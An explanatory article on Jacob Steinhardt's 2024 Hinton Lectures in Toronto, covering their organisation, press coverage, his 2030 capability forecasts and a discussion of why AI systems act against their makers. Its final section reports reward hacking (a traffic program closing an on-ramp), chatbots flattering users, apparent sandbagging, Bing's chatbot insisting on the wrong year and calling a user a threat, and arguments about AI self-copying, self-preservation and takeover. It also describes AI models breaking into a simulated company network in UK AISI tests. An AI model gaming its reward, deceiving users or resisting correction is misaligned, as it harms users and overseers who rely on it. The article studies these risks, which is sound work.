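# Jacob Steinhardt's 2024 Hinton Lectures on AI Safety

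## How the lectures were organised, run and received

The Hinton Lectures are an annual series of public talks in Toronto on AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. They are named after Geoffrey Hinton, the British-Canadian computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's AI. The first lectures took place on the evenings of 28 and 29 October 2024, under the title "AI Rising: Risk vs Reward". Hinton hosted them, and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, gave both talks. In the first, Steinhardt forecast what AI would be able to do by 2030 and described how AI systems can come to act against their makers' intentions. In the second, he discussed AI's risks to society and proposed some remedies. Much of what he said was specific enough to be checked now, two years later.

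Steinhardt's main examples were large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then converse, write code and carry out tasks. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage. The training program compares each prediction with the actual word and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves, and usually takes far less computing than the original training. This is relevant to the second talk, in which Steinhardt showed how people can fine-tune a released model for cyberattacks and other harmful purposes.

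### The organisers

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian non-profit that works on risk management for the financial sector, put the event on. When the Global Risk Institute (2024) announced the lectures on 8 October, it had 48 government and corporate members, drawn from banking, insurance, credit unions, asset management and pensions. The venue was the John W. H. Bassett Theatre in the Metro Toronto Convention Centre, with a livestream for everyone else. Sonia Baxendale, the institute's chief executive, said she was pleased to make the discussion "accessible to all". (The announcement also has Hinton warning of an "essential threat", presumably a slip for "existential".)

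The lectures were not the only AI event run by the institute, whose members include banks and pension managers. It also ran a session on managing the risks of generative AI and a summit on AI and environmental sustainability, as Rickwood (2024) reported in *AI Risks and Rewards in the Hinton Lecture Spotlight* for the Canadian site WhatsYourTech.

The AI Safety Foundation's role in 2024 is harder to pin down. The foundation is a registered charity whose stated purpose, in AI Safety Foundation's *AI alignment* (2026), is to spread awareness and scientific understanding of AI's catastrophic risks. The institute's October announcement did not mention it. A month later Rickwood wrote that the foundation "helped create" the lectures. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ Return* (2025), a press release from the following autumn, says that Hinton founded the series with the institute in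 2024, "in partnership with" the foundation. BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen*, an article labelled "presented by" the foundation, credits Hinton and the institute as the founders and the foundation only as organiser of the 2025 event. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists both the institute and the foundation as "founding partners" and calls the foundation the host.

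These accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since "partnership" can cover almost anything. But the earliest document omits the foundation, which has received more of the credit as it has taken over running the series. Most likely, the institute presented the 2024 event and people from the foundation did some of the work behind it. The two groups certainly overlapped. Hinton co-founded the foundation, and he and the Toronto researcher Roger Grosse were both on its board and on the committee that chose the speaker.

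### Speaker, host and committee

The five members of that committee were Hinton; Grosse; Beth Barnes, who founded METR, which measures what AI models can do; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Jade Leung of the UK government's AI Safety Institute. (Rickwood adds David Duvenaud, another Toronto researcher on the foundation's board, but the institute did not list him.) None of the five is a sceptic about AI risk, so it would have been surprising if they had chosen a sceptic to lecture. Hinton told the audience on the second evening that Steinhardt had been the most popular candidate.

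Steinhardt was then an assistant professor of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley. He had taken a doctorate at Stanford and, in 2019, worked as a research scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile by a non-profit that works on AI safety, highlights two of his earlier works. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that set out a research agenda for the field, and helped to design MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that became the most common test of language models' abilities. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funded one of his fellowships, has its own profile, *Jacob Steinhardt*, which lists among his interests truthfulness, forecasting progress in machine learning, and reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without achieving its purpose. These interests closely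 match the topics of the first lecture. He had also just founded a research lab, Transluce, that month.

Hinton needed less introduction. He had left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of the technology, as AP reported at the time, and his campaigning began in earnest then, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). On 8 October 2024, the day the institute announced the lectures, he and John Hopfield of Princeton won the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. The event came less than three weeks later, and the prize probably brought it more press coverage than anything on the programme did.

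### The two evenings

The organisers told reporters in Global Risk Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton and Jacob Steinhardt Press Conference at AI Lecture Series* (2024) that Monday's lecture would run from 5:30 to 7:00 pm and that both men would hold a half-hour news conference in a side room ten minutes later. Reporters who couldn't come could ask for a video link. On Tuesday Hinton again introduced Steinhardt, whose second talk closed the series.

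Hinton spoke briefly. In a Canadian Press report carried that night by CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, Tara Deschamps wrote that he reminded the audience of the dangers he had been warning about for several years: accidental disasters, joblessness, cybercrime, discrimination, and biological and existential threats. Rickwood's longer list also includes surveillance, military escalation and the confident-sounding false statements that language models produce. In both accounts, Hinton listed the dangers without arguing for them. He left the reasoning to Steinhardt, who had most of the evening.

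His first talk was titled "Emerging Challenges in AI: Breakthroughs and Risks for the Next Decade", and his second "AI in Society: Misuse, Markets, Mediators and Memes". The Global Risk Institute later put recordings and slides of both online in *AI RISING* (2024), with a summary of a few paragraphs for each. The summaries follow the order of the talks. The first evening went from the speed of recent progress to bad actors, misalignment (an AI system pursuing something other than what its designers or users intended) and existential threats, and the second covered the four topics in its title. Rickwood also reports, as the summaries do not, that Steinhardt praised Canadian efforts, including an AI task force at the University of Toronto and the federal government's pledge in April 2024 of more than $2.4 billion for AI, some of it for a national AI safety institute.

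Hinton said more off stage than on it. At the news conference he suggested a way to confirm that a video is genuine, and he talked about his prize money. He had given half of his share to Water First, an Ontario organisation that trains Indigenous communities to provide their own safe water. Deschamps quoted him explaining that land acknowledgements at public events are all very well, "but it doesn't stop Indigenous kids getting diarrhea".

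Hinton commented on jobs later, at a Monday dinner where about a dozen people joined the two speakers. A reporter from the Canadian broadcaster Global News attended, and *Why the 'godfather of AI' says Industrial Revolution-style job changes loom* (2024) reports Hinton's comments. He said the disruption was hard to gauge but could match that of the Industrial Revolution, because AI would mean that "average human intelligence isn't worth much anymore". He added that journalists were in trouble.

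Hinton's comparison with the Industrial Revolution is a thin basis for a forecast about the labour market. He gave no date or number, and in the same conversation he warned against modelling AI on "what's happened to other things", pointing out that the internet never produced beings more intelligent than people. That warning seems to count against his own comparison. The two remarks may be compatible if he used the Industrial Revolution only to convey the size of the change, without claiming that the outcome would be similar (for instance, that new kinds of work would eventually replace the old). Global News did not pursue this. Employment was not a theme of the lectures themselves either, and it doesn't come up in the institute's summaries apart from Hinton's one-word mention of joblessness at the start.

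### Press coverage

Five news items on the lectures appeared within a month, and no two of them had the same emphasis.

Deschamps opened with Hinton's thoughts on fake videos. Although the evening was held for Steinhardt's talk, she reached it only halfway through her report and gave it about as many paragraphs as the water charity. She reported that Steinhardt expected AI to be superhuman at mathematics, programming and hacking by 2030, and that he and Hinton differed over the odds of human extinction. The second Canadian Press report, iNFOnews.ca's *AI will get better than humans at cyber offence by 2030* (2024), focused more on Steinhardt. It covered mainly his prediction about exploits, which are ways of using a flaw in software or hardware to gain access or control, and deepfakes, which are digitally made or altered video, sound or images that show people saying or doing things they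 did not. It also included his reasoning that finding exploits means reading enormous amounts of code, which bores people but not AI systems. Misuse was only one of the evening's four topics, though, and the report did not mention markets, mediators or memes.

Global News focused on jobs and *The Terminator*, the latter because Hinton kept quoting the film's director, James Cameron. It also reported several remarks Steinhardt made at dinner, including one about Russia shutting off the power in Los Angeles and another about cloned voices flooding emergency lines. These may well reflect his views, but they can't be counted as part of the lectures unless they also appear in the recordings or slides. In the National Post, Knight (2024), *'Godfather of AI' issues a warning, while his colleague holds out hope*, emphasised the contrast between Hinton and Steinhardt, with a subheading about tales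 of AI that "veered wildly between humour and tragedy". Rickwood, writing on 22 November, was more interested in Toronto's AI institutions and spent several paragraphs on the energy use of data centres, the subject of the institute's separate environmental summit.

Nearly all the coverage left out Steinhardt's explanations. The Canadian Press, Global News and WhatsYourTech never mentioned reward hacking, although the institute included it in its few lines on the first talk. They also didn't explain fine-tuning, or why someone who is safe from today's chatbots might have something to fear from a modified copy. Global News came closest when it quoted Steinhardt on AI systems that "behave very strangely" and can copy themselves onto new computers. Some of this is normal in news, because a headline has room for a percentage but not for a training procedure. But the public got Steinhardt's conclusions,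 including figures such as 10 per cent and 2030, with little of the argument for them, and so had no way to judge whether to trust the numbers.

The institute gave no attendance figure for the theatre and no count of livestream viewers, so it is unknown how many people heard the full argument. The foundation later said in the sponsored BetaKit article that the response in 2024 had shown a real appetite for clear discussion of AI, but it was promoting tickets and gave no numbers. Other researchers don't seem to have published replies. The reporters from the Canadian Press, Global News and WhatsYourTech did not ask outside experts whether the forecasts were reasonable. This left Hinton as the only person to challenge Steinhardt in print, for not being worried enough.

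### Later editions

The organisers had billed the lectures as annual, but a spokesperson told Rickwood in November 2024 that future events were still undecided.

The lectures returned on 10 to 12 November 2025, in the same theatre and with a third evening added. The insurer Manulife joined as presenting sponsor. A committee of five, including Hinton, again chose the lecturer, Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI. Evans's best-known result follows on from Steinhardt's first talk. His team found that after a small amount of narrow training, a language model began to praise dictators and give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, an effect he calls emergent misalignment. The series has not given an attendance figure, but a photograph in Global Risk Institute's *The Hinton Lectures™* (2025) is captioned "a packed audience". Evans's slides and videos are available through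 *Hinton Lectures 2025* (Evans, 2025).

Paul Christiano gave the 2026 lectures, on 9 to 11 November. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center and developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. His three lectures covered alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), keeping control of AI that improves itself, and governance. The format had expanded by then, with a panel after each of the first two lectures. The panels included staff from the institute, Manulife and the telecoms company TELUS, all of which backed the event. This was the third edition, but press coverage misnumbered it. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, called it the inaugural one, and Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, called it the second.

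The tone changed more than the format between Steinhardt's lectures and Christiano's. At dinner in 2024, Steinhardt told Global News that he wasn't worried about the AI systems of the day taking over, but was troubled by bad actors and the loss of any shared sense of what is true. Christiano opened his first lecture by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years, which he called "the most important sentence". These statements are weak evidence of how expert opinion has changed, because they come from different men and because Steinhardt was speaking of the models of 2024, while Christiano was speaking of models still to come.

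## What Steinhardt predicted for 2030, and how it stands

Steinhardt forecast that AI would be "superhuman" at mathematics, programming and hacking by 2030. He told the audience on the first evening that AI would advance faster than many people expected, with surprises along the way. He also thought language models could become able to persuade or manipulate people. CKOM quoted him as seeing "significant headroom" for this if a company or government tried to train a model to persuade.

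Some of these forecasts are much easier to check than others. "Faster than many expect" depends on who the many are, and it is hard to be wrong in predicting surprises. The "superhuman" forecasts have a date, but in the press reports they don't specify which humans AI would surpass, or on which tasks. Steinhardt had been more specific in print. (The reports give no date for his odds of extinction and prosperity, so nobody can check those in the same way.)

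### The essay behind the forecasts

Steinhardt (2023) made much the same claims sixteen months before the lectures, in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, and showed his calculations. He published the essay on his blog, Bounded Regret, on 7 June 2023. "GPT-2030" is his name for a hypothetical language model in 2030. The press reports of the lectures mention none of the essay's calculations, so the figures below come from the essay, and he may not have given them in Toronto.

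The essay starts from the surprise that GPT-4 had caused that spring. Steinhardt thought people were surprised because they look at the best current system and add improvements that feel reasonable, which underestimates progress in a fast-moving field. He recommended first-order forecasts, which measure the past rate of progress and extend it, adjusting for anything likely to slow or speed it. In mathematics, for instance, the model Minerva had reached 50 per cent on a set of competition problems, and scores on that test had risen by more than 30 points in a year.

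Steinhardt also proposed a specific test of mathematical ability, in which GPT-2030 and the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego would each try to prove five random theorems from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. He put even odds on GPT-2030 both proving more of them than the median professor and being faster than the median on those it proved. That would make it better than a typical research mathematician at proving theorems someone else has stated, which is a much lower bar than outperforming the best mathematicians.

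Much of the essay is about how much work such a system could do. Whoever trains a model still has the hardware afterwards, so the cost of training gives a rough minimum for how many copies they can run. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and need one forward pass (one run through the model) for each. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a forward pass takes 3.5 × 10¹¹. The same computing would therefore pay for about 9 × 10¹¹ passes. Steinhardt took people to think at 380 words a minute, which at 1.33 tokens a word is about 500 tokens a minute:

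9 × 10¹¹ tokens ÷ 500 tokens a minute ≈ 1.8 × 10⁹ minutes ≈ 3,400 years

So for the computing that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI could have run 3,400 copies at human speed for a year.

For 2030 he assumed a training run of 10²⁸ operations, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. This doesn't pay for 33,000 times as many passes, because the model grows too and each pass costs more. Under the standard rule for dividing computing between a bigger model and more data, the number of passes grows with the square root of the total, so about 180-fold. He multiplied by another four because GPT-3 had been four times larger than the rule recommends. That gave 2.5 million years of work, which he marked down because developers might run short of text to train on. His final estimate was 1.8 million years, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million that covered only the middle half of his probability. (The markdown he describes,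 from 180-fold to about 100-fold, would really give 1.4 million, but the difference is trivial beside that range.)

In April 2023, GPT-4 wrote about 370 words a minute, close to human speed, and the smaller GPT-3.5 wrote about 1,200. Steinhardt guessed that models in 2030 would work at five times human speed. At that rate, 1.8 million copies could each do a year of human work in 2.4 months.

This last step is weaker than the others. The 1.8 million years is the amount of work that one training run's worth of computing can support, and making each copy faster doesn't create more computing. To finish in 2.4 months, a developer would need enough hardware to repeat the training run in that time. Elsewhere in the essay, Steinhardt allowed for training runs of up to 1.2 years. On the hardware for a run that long, the work would also take 1.2 years, however fast each copy ran. This still amounts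 to 1.5 million workers thinking around the clock, but finishing in 2.4 months would require about six times as many chips. Tom Davidson, who had published similar estimates, pointed out a related error in a passage about running fewer copies at 125 times human speed. Steinhardt estimated that 360,000 agents could each do a year's work in three days, but his own assumptions give about 14,400 agents.

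Steinhardt credited Hinton with the essay's argument about shared learning. Copies of a model are identical, so a developer can let each copy learn from its own conversations, average the resulting changes to their internal numbers, and apply the average to all of them. People can't pool their skills this way. If a million copies learned in parallel at human speed, they would accumulate about 2,500 years of experience every day.

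Steinhardt gave three reasons why this digital workforce would achieve less than its size suggests. Its skills would differ from a person's, so it would fail at some tasks that people find easy. Experiments would still take time and money, however quickly the model could think. It would also lack autonomy. Models in 2023 got stuck after a few thousand tokens of reasoning, and he guessed that GPT-2030 would run for "several human-equivalent days" before someone had to reset or redirect it. He expected the biggest effects in fields where these limits mostly don't apply. His best example was mathematics, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check proofs.

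### Objections at the time

The most important objection in the comments under the essay was that the abilities forecast for 2030 would arrive sooner. One reader pointed out that if GPT-2030 would greatly speed up AI research, the weaker models of 2027 would already speed it up a good deal. Steinhardt had predicted that the system would do much of the work of machine-learning research, but he didn't account for the effect of that work in his projections.

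The same reader doubted the limit of several days. He thought a system that could work reliably for a day on many kinds of task would soon manage weeks or months. Someone else replied that human employees can also work for weeks unsupervised, but they check in with a manager because their idea of what the manager wants goes out of date. I don't see how either side could settle this by argument alone, because the answer depends on what the check-ins are for.

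Other critics thought the forecasts were too high. A researcher who posts as Xuan cited studies in which transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, learned shortcuts to multi-step problems instead of the general method. Xuan didn't see how more data or computing power would fix that. Another reader objected to the phrase "human-equivalent years" of learning because a person who studies for years looks for gaps in their own knowledge, while a chatbot that learns from its users gets only what they happen to ask about.

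On hacking, several readers expected defenders to gain more than attackers, because software makers could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Others replied that many people run old software and some manufacturers cannot patch their products.

### Mathematics and programming

The essay cited a forecast from the prediction website Metaculus, which gave 2028 as the median year for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

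The results of autumn 2026 went far beyond Steinhardt's bet about combinatorics. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is roughly a hundred years of agent time, and the kind of parallel work Steinhardt had described. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge; OpenAI denies having seen that work. Terence Tao reported on his blog that Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof in November that needs no outside force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with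 AI, came the same month.

Famous problems could be a misleading sample, but OpenAI also tried a model on about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. In October it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported. The success rate was about 9 per cent, but no mathematician makes progress on hundreds of problems at once. Steinhardt's forecast for mathematics, in the sense he gave it, has come true more than three years early.

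The case for programming is a little less clear. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This result meets a standard like the one for the San Diego professors, but it is weaker evidence about large software projects, where much of the difficulty is deciding what to build.

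### Hacking

On the second evening, Steinhardt argued that AI would beat people at cyber offence mainly because it doesn't get bored reading code, though he also expected it to be meticulous. The essay makes another argument that seems stronger. It is easy to check whether an exploit works, so a model can get clear feedback, and it can practise on open-source code before attacking a real target.

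Events have supported the argument about patience. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported a speech by Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Horne said the danger was growing because attackers can now find old flaws on a huge scale, and that AI had not led to new kinds of attack. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, many of which anyone willing to read the code could presumably have found earlier.

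The best test of whole attacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. In April 2026 a model became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder test, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI planted no route into it. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems, starting from a machine with network access but no login details. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about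 $50. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to hold for much longer.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. OpenAI's usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, listed the others:

- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack.
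- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The software lacked the latest patches, and the network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks today.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the first stage of the break-in.

The absence of defenders probably matters most, because the runs had a median length of 15.4 hours, which would give an alert security team plenty of time to notice. The router mistake matters less because the models still had to defeat hardened services inside the network. AISI said they did so by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier test networks.

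None of this compares the models directly with people, which is what "superhuman" requires. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but none in the top tier, labelled "Elite". So the best human specialists probably still do some attacking work better than GPT-6 Astra. The models already seem far ahead on cost and stamina. GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in cost $168, which would not buy many hours of an expert's time.

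Steinhardt told his audience that criminals were just as likely as defenders to use AI. Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre went further in September 2026, warning that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). At the time, software makers were issuing patches at a record rate and nobody had seen a matching rise in attacks, much as the optimists commenting on the essay had hoped. Two months later, the centre reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. But Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, noted that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The victims were largely organisations that had neglected basic security, as the pessimists had expected.

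### Persuasion

According to the Global Risk Institute's summary, Steinhardt said that models would soon persuade people as effectively as humans do. Models now do better, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI persuader, and rated their agreement again. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and stood to win cash prizes. It moved opinion 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

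Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead came from volume. In his essay, Steinhardt had instead imagined a model practising manipulation on millions of users, like a con artist with far more victims to learn from. In the study, AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

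This result doesn't directly test the remark about headroom, which was about models *trained* to persuade. The experiments used general-purpose models with suitable instructions. If those already beat champion debaters, a model trained to persuade could presumably do better, so the remark seems right and may understate the potential.

When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to Steinhardt's unscrupulous company or government. A chatbot covertly argued against the views of 3,160 people on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single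 openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. For now, an assistant that quietly slants its answers seems much less of a threat than one that argues openly and at length.

### Autonomy and the pace of progress

METR's November report is also relevant to Steinhardt's guess that GPT-2030 would run for several human-equivalent days. The report measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models, or more than three working days.

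METR's measure differs from Steinhardt's, which was how long a model could work on whatever people gave it before it needed help. METR's tasks have checkable answers, and its horizon is the task length at which half the attempts fail, a lenient standard for anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. Zero Energy comes closer to Steinhardt's measure in one respect, because GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours without human help, but the goal was again narrow and success was easy to verify. Steinhardt's guess may already be right for tasks of this kind, but it hasn't been tested on open-ended work.

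METR found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Steinhardt's method of extending the trend would put it past 100 hours in the summer of 2027. Even that forecast could be too low, because a first-order forecast assumes a constant rate of growth, and in cyber security the rate has changed. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded even the revised trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

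This pattern is what we would expect if AI is speeding up AI research, as the reader who commented on the essay had argued. It doesn't prove that explanation, since more spending on chips or better training methods could produce the same pattern. But the reader was right about the timing in mathematics and very nearly right in hacking, while Steinhardt's main error was expecting progress to take longer than it did.

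## Why AI systems might act against their makers' intentions

In the first lecture, Steinhardt argued that AI systems often don't do what their makers want, even when no bad actor is involved. He began with small cases of misalignment, some of them comic, and ended with the possibility of AI overriding human control. Most of the small cases are well supported, but inferring a potential loss of control from them requires further assumptions.

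### The closed on-ramp

One of Steinhardt's examples was a system that was supposed to improve highway traffic flow but closed an on-ramp, a kind of failure called reward hacking. Designers often can't measure what they care about, so they train the system on a stand-in such as average speed. In reinforcement learning, the program tries out actions, and training adjusts it to repeat whatever scored well, even when those actions don't serve the designers' purpose.

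An invented example shows how closing a ramp can pay. Ten cars on a highway and five on a ramp all move at 50 km/h, so the mean speed is 50. With the ramp shut, the ten speed up to 90 and the five stand still:

(10 × 90 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 = 60 km/h

The score has risen by a fifth even though five drivers never arrive. If the designers had measured average travel time instead, the program would have scored very badly with the same trick.

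*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes an experiment in which a program controlled self-driving cars among simulated human drivers and was scored on the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks learned to merge a car into the traffic with little disturbance, while larger ones parked it on the ramp, which kept the highway clear. Steinhardt explained in a 2023 talk, *Aligning Massive Models*, that average speed was the simulator's default score, so real engineers could have made this mistake.

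Pan and his co-authors tested nine flawed scores in four simulations: traffic, a city's COVID-19 restrictions, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained neural networks on each flawed score and then graded them on the real goal. They also varied the size of the networks, with the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest. In five of the nine cases, larger networks did better on the flawed score and worse on the real goal. In four of those five, the change came suddenly at a particular size, so anyone extrapolating from smaller networks would have missed it. The researchers then built detectors that compared a network's behaviour with that of a smaller, trusted one. Each detector performed close to chance, or worse, on at least one task.

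Some of these failures are more convincing than others. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as misalignment because they had defined the real goal as low cost, though many patients would consider it good treatment. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the networks did not account for the political consequences.

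The on-ramp is the clearest failure of the five, but it is also extreme, because it was the only case the researchers tested in which the flawed score and the real goal tended to move in opposite directions. In the other cases, the two mostly rose and fell together, and some programs still learned to exploit the difference. That is arguably more worrying, because a designer who checked whether the score tracked the goal would have found that it did.

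The traffic program represented only positions and speeds, not commuters, so it could not have intended to strand anyone. The case shows that a system can defeat its makers' purpose without any intent.

### Chatbots that flatter, underperform and argue

Language models are harder to discuss without attributing intent to them, because they write like people. Steinhardt next described models that echo the user's views, models that give worse answers to users who seem less educated, and a Bing chatbot that insisted on the wrong year.

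Steinhardt described the echoing in more detail in the 2023 talk. If a conversation reveals the user's opinions, the model becomes more likely to give matching answers to subjective questions. Only models with more than about 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) did this. Like the on-ramp, it is an unwanted behaviour that appears only in larger models.

There are at least two ordinary explanations for why a model tends to agree with its users, and neither requires it to have a plan to please anyone. A model that has learned to continue text will often continue an opinionated conversation by agreeing with the opinions in it. Companies also train models on human ratings, and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, points out in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that raters often prefer hearing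 what they already believe to hearing the truth.

The second case is sandbagging, or performing below one's real ability for some users or in some settings. The experiment behind it is most likely by Perez and colleagues (2022). They added a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and reported less accurate answers for the "very uneducated" users.

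This is the weakest of Steinhardt's cases. A month before the lectures, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff reported in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) that they couldn't reproduce the effect. They gave six newer models 750 reasoning questions with similar biographies and found no significant difference. If anything, the "uneducated" users got very slightly better answers.

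Their result doesn't refute the original, however. They didn't use TruthfulQA, where a model can guess which misconception an uneducated person would hold and repeat it. Reasoning problems often have no popular wrong answer to repeat. Vaugrante and colleagues also found no overall benefit from asking models to think step by step, which had produced large gains in earlier studies, so their test may not be sensitive enough to detect some real effects. The effect may well have existed in the models of 2022 but not in those of 2024. Even then, "sandbagging" is a loaded word for it, because it suggests someone who knows the answer and holds it back. A model could produce the same pattern just by writing the kind of reply that usually follows such a biography.

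In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where to see the latest *Avatar* film. The chatbot replied that the film wasn't out yet because the year was 2022, and when the user corrected it, it told him he was wrong and asked for an apology. The mistake about the date is unsurprising in a model whose training text came from before 2023. Steinhardt was interested in the chatbot's insistence. He said in the 2023 talk that human ratings reward a model for convincing people that it has done a good job, which it can do either by doing a good job or by persuading them that they are wrong. This is a hypothesis about Bing, whose insistence could also have come from the many online arguments in its training text in which nobody backs down.

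Steinhardt admitted he didn't know how to define intent, so he defined deception without it. He called an output deceptive if it is misleading and earns a higher reward than an honest one would. By that standard, Bing's error about the year was only an error, and its insistence was deceptive only if insisting had scored well in training. This seems a sensible definition for an engineer, who can at least investigate what the training rewarded. It is less useful for predicting what a model would do after training, when the danger of losing control arises.

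### From odd behaviour to loss of control

According to the Global Risk Institute, Steinhardt was concerned that AI systems could copy themselves, adapt quickly to new situations and coordinate better than humans. These abilities would make a misaligned system hard to stop. A program that has spread to thousands of computers, which Steinhardt compared to a virus according to Global News, is harder to switch off than one running on a single machine. Fast adaptation would give people less time to respond, and copies of one model could work together without the rivalries that slow human groups down.

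These abilities are a threat only if the system has some reason to use them against people, and the examples don't show one. If engineers change the traffic program's score to travel time and retrain it, the program can't resist and the problem goes away. The same is true of a flattering chatbot. People would lose control only if a system kept pursuing an unwanted aim after they noticed, and could prevent them from correcting it.

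Steinhardt had offered part of the missing argument in 2023, although it isn't clear how much he repeated in Toronto. People write text and code for reasons, he said, so a model that learns to imitate them also learns goal-directed behaviour, and a little reinforcement learning could bring this out. When models are trained on human ratings, a more capable model has more ways to earn approval, and the raters find it harder to rule out the bad ways. He also expected models to gain more power to act. His example was again Bing, which had looked up Marvin von Hagen, a user who had posted about tricking it, and told him he was a threat to its "security and privacy". The chatbot could do nothing about this, but Steinhardt noted that if it had been able to flag content for moderation, it could have flagged everything von Hagen wrote.

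In his essay, Bengio argues that a system good at finding ways to reach its goal may try to preserve itself even if nobody asked it to, because staying in operation and gaining control over its surroundings are useful for almost any goal. Researchers call these instrumental goals. Imitating human writing may strengthen the tendency, since that writing is full of people trying to survive and stay in charge. Bengio stresses that words like "seek" and "try" are shorthand, as when we say that a plant seeks sunlight, so the argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or have human desires.

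An AI system has reason to preserve itself only if it plans far enough ahead to benefit from surviving. A model that gets its reward for finishing a task this afternoon gains little from still existing next year. Much of the disagreement about AI takeover is over whether training will produce longer-term aims, and the on-ramp and flattery examples provide very little evidence on that question.

Hinton told Global News that week that what matters is whether people can keep AI from ever wanting control. If a system smarter than us does want it, he said, "we're screwed". That may be right, but the danger he describes depends on whether such a system would want control.

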